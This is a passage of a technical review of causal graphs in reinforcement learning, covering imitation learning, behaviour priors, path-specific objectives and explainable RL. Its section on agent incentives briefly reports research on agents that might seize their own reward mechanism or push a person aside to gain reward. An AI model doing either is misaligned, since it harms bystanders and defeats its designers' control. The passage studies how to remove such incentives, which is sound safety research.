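Syed also tried graph encoders, small neural networks that turn the graph into inputs for the policy. On the 5 × 5 key task, an encoder with fixed random weights raised the area from 0.37 to 0.48, and one trained together with the policy reached 0.585. Shuffling the graph reduced the trained encoder's result to 0.39. With ten runs, neither the gain (p ≈ 0.14) nor the loss after shuffling (p ≈ 0.22) was statistically significant, and the gain didn't carry over to the 6 × 6 version. Both encoders ignore the direction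 of arrows, so they can't distinguish "key opens door" from the same link reversed. That matters little with three familiar relations, but ignoring direction would discard much of the information in a causal graph.

Other researchers have had better results with extra inputs. Wardenga and colleagues added information from a knowledge graph to the inputs of a DQN agent in seven MiniGrid tasks. On average, the agent with the graph reached the best reward in about half as many steps as the same agent without it, and in about a third as many on the most complex tasks. But their program generated the graph from the full grid, including the position and state of every object, while the agent by itself saw only part of the room. The graph could therefore supply facts about the current room that the agent couldn't see, as well as general rules about keys and doors.

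*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a master's thesis by Nathan Ludlow, used a trained encoder and combined the knowledge graph with a second graph of the current scene. In some environments, agents needed about a third as many steps to reach the same reward. They kept their advantage after Ludlow removed half of the graph's nodes. A mask that treats missing relations as irrelevant would probably fail after such a loss, but a trained network can learn to use what remains. These results suggest that Syed's finding applies to simple features that repeat the observation, not to extra inputs in general.

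### Records of sepsis patients

The only real data in Syed's study are records of 16,912 intensive care stays by 11,996 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient died in hospital in 29.6% of the stays. The agent chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. It received 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died. It learned entirely from the records, without treating anyone.

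The graph came from a large medical vocabulary and contained 59 concepts and 736 relations. Syed compared agents with no graph, extra inputs and bonuses, but didn't test a mask, because a clinically valid one would have been a major project in itself. A standard program then estimated from the records how well each agent's policy would work:

| Use of the graph | Estimated value (95% interval) |
|---|---|
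| None | 8.83 ± 0.29 |
| Extra inputs | 8.79 ± 0.27 |
| Bonuses | 8.87 ± 0.28 |

The largest difference is 0.08 points. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so this would correspond to about a quarter of a percentage point in survival, ignoring discounting. An earlier comparison with one seed suggested that extra inputs hurt and bonuses helped, but both effects disappeared over five seeds. Many other comparisons in this field use only a few runs, so they could easily contain similar false results.

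Syed suggests that the graph was too incomplete to help. The inputs and bonuses used five clinical concepts, but two, tissue hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) and organ dysfunction, had no relations left in the graph. Even a complete graph might not have helped much, because none of the five concepts is a treatment. Many of the links Syed describes connect a condition to its measurements, such as low blood pressure to the blood-pressure readings, and don't show which treatment would help.

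Even with a better graph, the estimated values could also be biased for all three agents if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records, as in the clinic where the records omitted age. The study therefore provides no evidence that the graph improved treatment decisions, and its intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit or harm.

### Changing the place and changing the content

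Syed varied where the knowledge entered training, but that knowledge always described the environment. The mask turned facts such as "key opens door" into limits on behaviour, and this translation caused its failures. None of the experiments included a rule that someone wanted the agent to follow for its own sake, such as ignoring the colour of the walls. The results therefore can't show whether a mask, a bonus or an input is the best way to enforce such a rule.

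*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) reports a similar comparison with advice about actions. The agent defended a simulated computer network, and a partly trained agent, the teacher, recommended actions. Over ten runs per method, adding the recommendation to the agent's inputs made no noticeable difference, as in Syed's study. A mask gave the agent a high score from the start, though performance dipped as the researchers withdrew it. When the policy was trained to match the recommendations, it reached the teacher's level in about 20 episodes, compared with 110 for ordinary PPO.

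Bonuses for following the advice had no noticeable effect, unlike in Syed's study. The form of the bonuses may explain this difference, rather than the kind of knowledge. Tholl and colleagues gave 2.5 points for the recommended action and 1 point for another action on the same computer, instead of using potentials. Their advice also described how to score well, so it was a behaviour prior whose quality the reward could measure.

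*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel for human preferences. A robot arm carries a mug past a person, a table and a laptop, and has to infer from demonstrations what the user cares about. An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" shows which of the 19 numbers describing the scene should affect the reward. *Masked IRL* compares correct lists of the relevant numbers with lists from a language model, which sometimes contain mistakes. It also compares a hard version, which deletes the other numbers, with a soft version, which penalises the learned reward for changing when those numbers change.

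With correct lists, both versions did better than using the instruction alone. With the language model's lists, the hard version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version still worked well. Hwang and colleagues think the hard version had deleted numbers that mattered and so couldn't learn from them. The same weakness therefore appears when the knowledge concerns a person's wishes, because a program can record a preference wrongly, even though the preference itself can't be false in the way that a claim about a lock can.

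Other studies change the content of the knowledge. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions in a game about picking mushrooms. An instruction names one mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of a feature, such as blue mushrooms being worth −2. In simulations, instructions worked better when the learner made only one choice, under supervision. Descriptions worked better when it made many later choices alone, because an instruction is no use once the named mushroom is unavailable. Neither kind of message described how actions change the environment.

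*Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, 2010) compared a prior about the environment with a combined prior about the environment and the policy, neither of which was a graph. One test was a grid world with coloured squares, where colour was irrelevant and a good policy was to go east until reaching a wall, then south. A learner that only preferred simple environments invented many hidden states to account for the colours and couldn't learn them well. One of the methods that also preferred environments with simple policies learned faster. It used the preference about policies as a clue to what the environment was like, and the agent didn't have to obey it as a rule.

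An experiment that varies both the content and the place could use the key task. The fact would be that wall colour affects nothing else in the room, and the rule would be that the agent must not rely on wall colour. Both remove arrows from the same variable. Each statement could enter through four parts of the training process:

| Where it enters | As a fact | As a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Predict everything else without using colour | Practise in simulated rooms with random colours |
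| Reward | Use potentials that ignore colour | Penalise the agent if repainting would change its action |
| Inputs of the policy | Remove colour | Remove colour |
| Inputs of the critic | Remove colour | Keep colour |

The researchers would run every version in two environments. In one, colour is irrelevant, so the fact is true and obeying the rule does not hinder the agent. In the other, colour shows where the key lies, so the fact is false and obeying the rule makes the key harder to find. They would measure how fast the agent learns, its final reward, how often repainting the walls changes its action, and how well it does in white rooms. With 30 runs per condition, the experiment needs 480 runs, plus 60 without either statement. Syed ran all the grid experiments on one Apple computer without a graphics processor, so the amount of computation should be manageable.

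The versions that remove colour from the policy's inputs would be identical programs, so any difference in their scores would be due to chance. If the agent took longer to find the key in the second environment, the delay would count as an error in the version based on the fact and as an accepted consequence of compliance in the version based on the rule. The other three rows could show whether the two kinds of prior need different methods.

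## Graphs that say which reasons an agent may act on

In a causal graph of a decision, the action is a variable, and the arrows into it come from the variables that are allowed to influence it. For the key task, a designer might draw arrows into the action from the agent's position, the key and the door, but not from the colour of the walls. If the agent is copying a human expert, the same graph could also be a claim about how the expert chooses, which may be false. Much of the evidence about such graphs comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert's actions instead of from rewards.

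### Copying the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by imitating a driver. It learns from video of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, the program can learn to predict braking from the light and ignore the road. When the program drives by itself, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A program trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

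Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. The imitator treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as a reason for it. Testing the imitator on more recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those too. De Haan and colleagues cite simulated driving results for two programs, only one of which received the car's recent path. That program predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far as the other and had 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4.

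De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simpler tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's inputs. In the video game Pong, the imitator with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

### Searching for the right inputs

Each of n inputs either has an arrow into the action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. With 30 inputs, that is over a billion, too many to train a policy for each. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act according to any of them:

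π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

G is a list of ones and zeros, one for each input, and x ⊙ G sets every input without an arrow to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a blocked input from one that happens to be zero. During training, the program repeatedly draws new lists at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. If the inputs are the pedestrian, the speed and the brake light, setting G to (1, 1, 0) gives a policy that ignores the brake light, without further training.

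The recordings can't show which list is right, so the program needs new evidence. De Haan and colleagues tried two ways of getting it:

- **Asking the expert.** The program drives with a mixture of graphs and picks out the situations where their policies disagree most, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. The expert says what to do, and each graph's score depends on how well its policy matches the answers.
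- **Running the policies.** The program tries one graph per episode and uses the total reward as its score.

Instead of testing every graph, the program assumes that each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, estimates those amounts by linear regression, and tries the promising graphs more often. With 30 inputs, it estimates about 30 numbers instead of a billion. This shortcut could miss inputs that are useful only in combination.

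Both methods found the correct graph in the two tasks with few inputs, a car climbing out of a valley and a one-legged hopping robot. After tens of episodes of running the policies, the imitator performed almost as well as one without the extra input. A standard imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot. In the video games, where the program first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, running the policies also helped, but asking the expert didn't.

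Switching off an input removes a single reason only if that input represents a single thing. To test this, the researchers replaced the car task's three inputs with three numbers, each a mixture of all the originals. The final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the program ran the policies, and from −140 to −165 when it asked the expert.

### When a person supplies the graph

Someone who knows that braking switches on the light can choose the right list without queries or trial episodes. To check that the light doesn't influence the driver, they could switch it on and see whether the driver brakes. But a designer can also forbid an input that the expert uses.

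The expert's own reasons may also be a poor guide if the imitator has different sensors. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing. The imitator doesn't, but has a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal, so using the compass creates a misleading link between the action and the outcome:

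outcome ← wind → compass ← heading → action

The researchers supply the causal diagram, and a program looks for a set of inputs that leaves no such link open. It keeps the robot's position, joint angles and speeds but drops the compass. Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when copying an expert in this way achieves the expert's performance. The maze doesn't fully meet this condition, because the expert uses a heading that the imitator can't observe. Tagor and colleagues argue that the remaining inputs contain enough information for a good approximation.

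They trained four imitation algorithms with all the inputs and again with the inputs chosen from the diagram, then changed the distribution of the wind. In two further mazes, a humanoid robot had a vibration sensor that tremors disturbed. These are the success rates of the best algorithm in each group:

| Maze | Expert | All inputs | Inputs chosen from the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
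| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The results for the large humanoid maze are too close to tell apart, but the other differences are clear. Even with the right inputs, one algorithm solved the large four-legged maze only 7.3% of the time. Before the wind changed, imitators with the compass earned about as much as those without it, and sometimes slightly more. A designer who tested only under the training conditions would have had no reason to remove the compass.

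Few people could draw a causal graph for a camera image, but people can point out what matters in it. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) let a teacher stick small markers on important objects and talk while demonstrating a task. The program blacks out everything in the training images except the objects the teacher marked or mentioned. It also trains the robot to work out the markers' positions from the images.

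Ten people had five minutes per method to teach a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In that time they gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or 11 without. The researchers then trained the robot with each method on about seven minutes of pooled demonstrations. The robot succeeded in over 77% of tests with markers and speech, compared with about 40% for ordinary copying. The tests covered only nine layouts, with three training runs per method, and eight of the ten teachers had interacted with robots before. Some of the gain may come from the marker positions, which show where to reach as well as what to look at.

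When the robot works alone, nobody blacks out its images, so a second network learns to extract the same features from the full picture. That network could still rely on a forbidden object. For example, if a bowl always stood beside the cup during training, the network could infer the cup's position from the bowl. Dai and colleagues also train this network on extra images with the objects in other places, which should reduce the risk. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the human looked, instead of markers, to combat causal confusion.

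### Charging the agent for using information

Instead of removing an input, a designer can make the agent pay for using it. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy, π₀, which receives less information than the agent does. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL[π(· | xₜ) ‖ π₀(· | xₜᴰ)] ) ].

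Here xₜ is everything the agent's policy receives, xₜᴰ is the part that the reference policy also receives, and α sets the price. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ:

KL[π ‖ π₀] = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a)).

The penalty is zero when the agent's policy and the reference policy are identical. It is infinite if the agent takes an action that the reference policy never takes, so giving an action zero probability in the reference policy works like a hard action mask.

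The program trains the reference policy alongside the agent to match the agent as closely as its own inputs allow. If the reference policy received all the agent's inputs, it could copy the agent exactly and the penalty would disappear. The designer therefore controls what the penalty discourages by choosing which inputs to hide from the reference policy.

Suppose the key is on the left in blue rooms and on the right in red ones, and the two colours are equally common. The agent turns left with probability 0.9 in blue rooms and 0.1 in red ones. A reference policy that doesn't receive the colour can do no better than turning left half the time, so the penalty before applying α is

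0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37.

If the agent didn't use colour, the reference policy could match it and the penalty would be zero.

The weight of the penalty, α, determines how strictly the agent follows the rule. If turning the correct way is worth 1 more than turning the wrong way, the best policy turns the correct way 73% of the time when α = 1, but over 99.9% of the time when α = 0.1, so with the smaller weight the agent relies on colour almost as if there were no penalty.

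Tirumala and colleagues use the penalty to speed up learning, not to enforce rules. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It earns 10 points for each part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. Many agents learned only to walk to the target and never discovered the reward for moving the box. What the reference policy learned depended on its inputs:

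| Inputs of the reference policy | Behaviour it learned |
|---|---|
| Joint positions and speeds | Wandering around |
| The same, plus the box | Pushing the box around |
| The same, plus the targets | Walking towards the targets |

Agents learned fastest when their reference policy received information about the joints and the box. A reference policy that has learned to push boxes leads the agent to keep trying to push them, which makes the agent more likely to find the larger reward. In three other tasks, a reference policy always helped, and hiding some information from it worked better than hiding none. When the task involved only walking or jumping, a reference policy that received only information about the joints tended to work best. Each learning curve averages five runs with the method's best settings.

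A badly chosen form for the reference policy can pull the agent towards an action that is never right. Suppose an agent should steer to −1 when a light is off and +1 when it is on, and the reference policy doesn't take the light as an input. If the reference policy has to be a single bell curve, it will be centred at 0, between the two correct actions.

These behaviour priors are learned from the agent's own experience and are not causal graphs, so only the mechanism is comparable. Hiding colour from the reference policy resembles leaving the arrow from colour to the action out of a causal graph. But the agent's own policy can still depend on colour, and does so whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

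### Routes to reward that the agent may not use

A designer may also object to how an agent gets its reward, whatever information it uses. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some variables are marked as decisions and others as utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use such diagrams to identify which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe or control. For example, a program that screens job applications may have an incentive to use ethnicity, and a reinforcement learning agent may have an incentive to take control of its own reward mechanism.

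*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents as if the forbidden part of such a path were missing. They call a variable "delicate" if people can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

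Their small example has an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short way. The designer marks the person's position as delicate, and the program calculates each plan's reward as though the person stayed on the path:

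| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward with the person's position held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, while the agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way. In general, ordinary training maximises E[U(a, Zₐ)], where U is the total reward and Zₐ is the value that the delicate variable takes after action a. The path-specific objective is

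E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the value it would have taken after some default action ā. The designer can estimate this value by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or by holding it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

The agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but some designers might not want an agent to profit from its own accidents.

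The diagram describes the environment, and the choice of which route to cut is the behaviour prior. A factual mistake in the diagram can therefore defeat the rule. Suppose the diagram has a separate variable for whether the path is clear, and the designer forgets that this variable depends on where the person stands. The program holds the person's position fixed but still lets the push clear the path, so the agent earns 10 for pushing.

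Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect doesn't prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a simulated recommendation system, in which users grow fonder of the topics they see and visit more often when the recommendations are good. An ordinary system benefits from making users' tastes more predictable. The researchers used a path-specific objective that marked tastes as delicate, to remove the incentive to change them, but still let the system try to increase users' loyalty. Over 100 runs, this objective reduced the change in tastes with little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Tastes still changed, because accurate recommendations keep showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

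The method is therefore safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so in practice the designer needs a good simulator. The designer must also be able to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is difficult for something like a belief. Deciding which variables count as delicate is an ethical question.

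### Editing the concepts a policy receives

A rule about wall colour is easiest to enforce if the policy has a separate input for wall colour. A concept bottleneck provides such inputs by using one network to turn the image into a short list of named concepts, such as "the key is on the left", and passing only that list to the policy. Deleting a concept from the list removes its arrow into the action in the causal graph.

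In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used this design to find and fix a previously unknown problem in Pong, where the agent's goal differed from the intended one. *CDE* (2025) notes that human experts pruned that system's list of concepts.

Choosing concepts by hand takes time and expertise. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice by keeping the concepts that best separate situations where the same action has different values. The selected concepts performed as well as hand-picked ones or better. They also increased the benefit of having a person correct the network's mistakes about individual concepts while the agent was running. But the method selects concepts because they are useful, so it would keep wall colour if it helped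 the agent find the key. The designer still has to decide which useful concepts to allow.

Some concepts matter far more than others to how well an agent plays. *Prism* (2026) tested a Go-playing agent by replacing its moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 others, the win rate fell by less than 5%. *Prism* also reports that removing three concepts raised the win rate, which is impossible if the agent was already winning every game.

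A learned concept may also not match its name. In *GRAIL* (2026), an agent playing the video game Kangaroo learned the concept "left of ladder", but sometimes applied it to a ladder on a different platform. The agent still scored reasonably well, so its scores did not reveal the error. A person who edited the concept relying on its name would have changed the agent's behaviour in unexpected ways.

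### Lost reward, proxies and missing evidence

Forbidding a useful input lowers the best return the agent can get. Suppose wall colour shows which of two corners holds the key. An agent that tries the correct corner first reaches the goal on its tenth action, and one that tries the wrong corner first needs sixteen. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.39 and 0.21. An agent that uses colour always gets 0.39, while one that ignores it averages 0.30, about 23% less. In a building where the colours have the opposite meaning, the agent that learned to use colour gets 0.21 until it retrains, while the agent that ignores colour still averages 0.30.

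Raman and colleagues give a general limit on this loss:

V(best policy) − V(restricted policy) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest difference in an action's value between two situations that the restricted agent can't tell apart. In their example, the agent moves around a ring of four states and earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3. If it knows only whether the state's number is even, it averages 9.5, the best possible. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by three, it averages 9.1, because it can't distinguish state 1, where it should stay, from states 2 and 4, where it should move. These figures fit γ = 0.9, which makes ε = 1.9 and the limit 380, although the average loss is only about 0.4. For the even-number concept, ε and the limit are both zero. The formula can therefore confirm that an input is unnecessary, but it says little about the cost of losing a useful one. Training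 the agent with and without the input gives a better estimate.

The restriction may also fail because another input carries the same information. Suppose the carpet matches the walls in nine out of ten rooms. An agent that doesn't receive wall colour can use the carpet as a proxy and choose the correct corner 90% of the time. Repainting the walls wouldn't change its action, so the agent would pass the obvious test of whether it follows the rule. A program that screens job applications without receiving ethnicity could use applicants' addresses in the same way. Penalising the agent for using information has the same weakness. If the reference policy can see the carpet, it can match an agent that relies on the carpet, and the penalty is zero.

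The designer must therefore decide whether the rule forbids only the direct use of colour or also the use of proxies. The rule can't forbid everything correlated with colour, because the key's position is also correlated with it, and the agent would then not be allowed to look at the key. Bottlenecks have a related problem called leakage, in which concepts carry more information than their names suggest. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, leaves open whether arranging related concepts in a graph would cause leakage.

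As with any rule about behaviour, transition data can't show that the designer has forbidden the wrong input. Rewards can show how much reward the agent loses by following the rule, but not whether the rule is worth that loss. If de Haan and colleagues' program ran its policies in rooms where colour marks the key, it would restore the arrow that the designer had removed.

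## What each kind of graph lets people explain

Someone who asks why the agent picked up the key may want to know what picking it up leads to, or what made the agent choose to do it. People can use an environment graph to answer the first question, because it shows that an agent with the key can open the door and that the goal is behind the door. The second question is about the agent, so answering it requires a graph whose arrows into the action come from the things that actually influence the agent's choice.

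Suppose that in every training room the key is on the left if the walls are blue and on the right if they are red. One agent goes wherever it sees the key. Another ignores the key and turns left in blue rooms and right in red ones. Both agents end up with the key, and a program that explains actions with the environment graph gives the same answer for both, that the key opens the door. The key does open the door, but the second agent turned left because the walls were blue, and it would walk to an empty corner if somebody swapped the colours.

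### Chains of causes from a hand-drawn graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses an environment graph that a person draws by hand to answer "why" and "why not" questions. Its action influence model is an SCM in which each arrow belongs to an action. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and attack. In the graph for this game, which has nine variables and four actions, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent chooses to train soldiers.

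The person supplies the arrows, and the program fits the equations by regression while the agent trains. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took. The agent never uses the graph.

The program answers "why did you build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. More depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. Long chains can overwhelm people, so the program keeps only the first and last links. It answers "why not build barracks?" by working out the conditions under which barracks would be the best choice and comparing them with the present state. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and those conditions include having three, so the answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings. In the key task, the answer to "why not go to the door?" would be that the agent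 doesn't have the key yet.

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six tasks. The program finds the variable that would change most at the next step and picks the action attached to that change. This assumes that the agent takes the action that best follows the optimal policy, so the program predicts what a competent agent would do. With the best type of equation for each task, accuracy ranged from 57% for a walking robot to 95% for StarCraft II. Fitting the equations took at most 0.144 seconds with linear regression and 3.33 seconds with neural networks.

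The researchers then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly between four kinds of explanation. Participants watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Afterwards they predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
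|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without an explanation had learned almost nothing useful from the clips. People scored significantly higher with the ordinary causal chain than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the list of variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version didn't lead to significantly higher scores than either.

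Participants also rated the ordinary chains as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of variables, but did not rate them significantly higher for understanding the agent. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

The higher scores could come from learning about the game instead of the agent. An agent that plays sensibly does what the game rewards, so anyone who learns from the chains that barracks produce soldiers can predict it better. People with more StarCraft II experience didn't score higher, which counts against this explanation, although the simplified game differs from the one they knew. An agent that sometimes acted for odd reasons would have been a clearer test.

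### A readable copy of the policy

The same four researchers acknowledge this limit in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Because the equations model the environment, they show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. The follow-up therefore trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent's policy, using records of what the agent did in each state. The branch that leads to an action gives the conditions under which the tree selects that action.

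The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the environment equations in all six tasks:

| Task | Possible actions | Best environment equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

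The program then combines the tree with the hand-drawn graph, keeping only the conditions that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In the paper's example, the tree gives two conditions for building a supply depot, the number of soldiers and the number of barracks, and the program drops the second. This filter removes irrelevant details when the agent is sensible, but it can hide the agent's real reason when the agent has a bad habit. For the agent that follows wall colour, the tree could correctly include the condition "the walls are blue", but the program would delete it because wall colour isn't on any path from turning left to reaching the goal.

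The follow-up also adds a prediction of a later action that the present one makes possible, such as "train soldiers so that you can attack". In a study with 90 people, each participant saw three scenarios with a different kind of explanation in each. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Tree, chain and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
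| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The causal chain alone was significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario. The fuller explanation was better than none in all three scenarios, but better than the causal chain in only one, the building task, where participants had to say what they would do next rather than what the agent would do. The largest gain was therefore on a question about the task, the kind an environment graph is best suited to answer.

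### A causal model that also trains the agent

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the arrows from the agent's experience, but people still have to choose the variables. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first helps predict the second even when all the other inputs are known. Small neural networks then serve as the equations, with weights that show how much each variable matters under a given action.

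To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, with the agent's own policy choosing the later actions, and traces the arrows that lead to reward. In another StarCraft II task, the agent earns a reward for each new soldier. One explanation shows that building supply depots raises their number from 7 to 11, which allows more barracks. It also shows that after four steps the agent has six soldiers instead of none.

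The agent can also practise in simulations generated by the same model. Across four tasks, agents that trained this way learned about as well as agents that trained with ordinary dense models, so the readable structure reduced reward only slightly. In another environment, built to contain misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for a similar network that started with every possible arrow.

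The learned graph for the soldier-building task has no arrow from the number of workers to money, although workers earn the money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not tried building workers often enough to reveal the link. A person who knew the game would have included the arrow.

Yu and colleagues interpret another missing arrow differently. In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, the program found no causes for whether the craft is resting, because it had too few chances to observe this under the agent's policy. They conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the policy. But an agent could be trying to land and rest and rarely succeed, which would also leave too little data to find the causes.

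Yu and colleagues also argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is partly right, because the policy learns from the model's predictions, including its mistakes. But the policy is a separate PPO network, and the graph doesn't restrict its inputs. If wall colour indicates the key's position in the rooms where the agent trains, the policy can learn to follow colour even though the model correctly has no arrow from colour to the door. The paper reports no study with people, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone.

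### A graph fitted to a trained agent

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) starts with an agent that has already finished training. Experts choose a short list of meaningful variables, such as the number of each type of unit in a strategy game. The program replays the agent's episodes and estimates, for each ordered pair of variables, how much the first changes the second when the others stay the same. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if the 95% interval of the estimates excludes zero. With 14 variables, there are 182 pairs to test.

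The global graph covers all episodes, and a local graph gives the strength of each arrow in one situation. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, one local graph linked more barracks to more of the agent's Ranged units, and more Ranged units to fewer enemy Heavy units. The agent then built a Ranged unit, which destroyed a Heavy one.

These graphs mix the rules of the game with the behaviour of both players. Zhang and colleagues say in their slides that the global graph shows how the agent's overall behaviour influences the environment. The paper states that the graphs should match the policy's behaviour over the recorded episodes and are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning or its network's computations.

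To test the match, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action as a variable and predicted it from the local graph:

| Task | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time to build the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 0.5 s |

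A standard causal search program needed between 1.7 and 23.2 seconds for the same graphs. CausalXRL predicted better than the decision tree in the three larger tasks, but the test has two weaknesses. It leaves out situations where the graph shows no cause for the action, which the graph can't explain. The prediction also uses variables that the graph does not list as causes of the action, so high accuracy doesn't show that the listed causes are enough to account for the action.

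Which arrows appear also depends on the interval the program uses. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from an example graph. One ran from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units, although barracks are the only buildings that can produce them. At 99%, the graph also lost both arrows between the agent's own Heavy and Ranged units, which represent the trade-off that the paper uses to illustrate an explanation.

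Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system, each answering prediction questions under two conditions. All eight answers were correct with the local graph. Four of eight were correct when the players could instead look back at earlier states and see a standard measure of each input's importance. One sample question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, and a player can look for the answer in the graph's arrows. On a five-point scale, the players gave the local graphs average scores between 4.38 and 4.63 for explanation quality and between 4.00 and 4.75 for trust. They gave no trust ratings for the other condition. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for statistical comparison.

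### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

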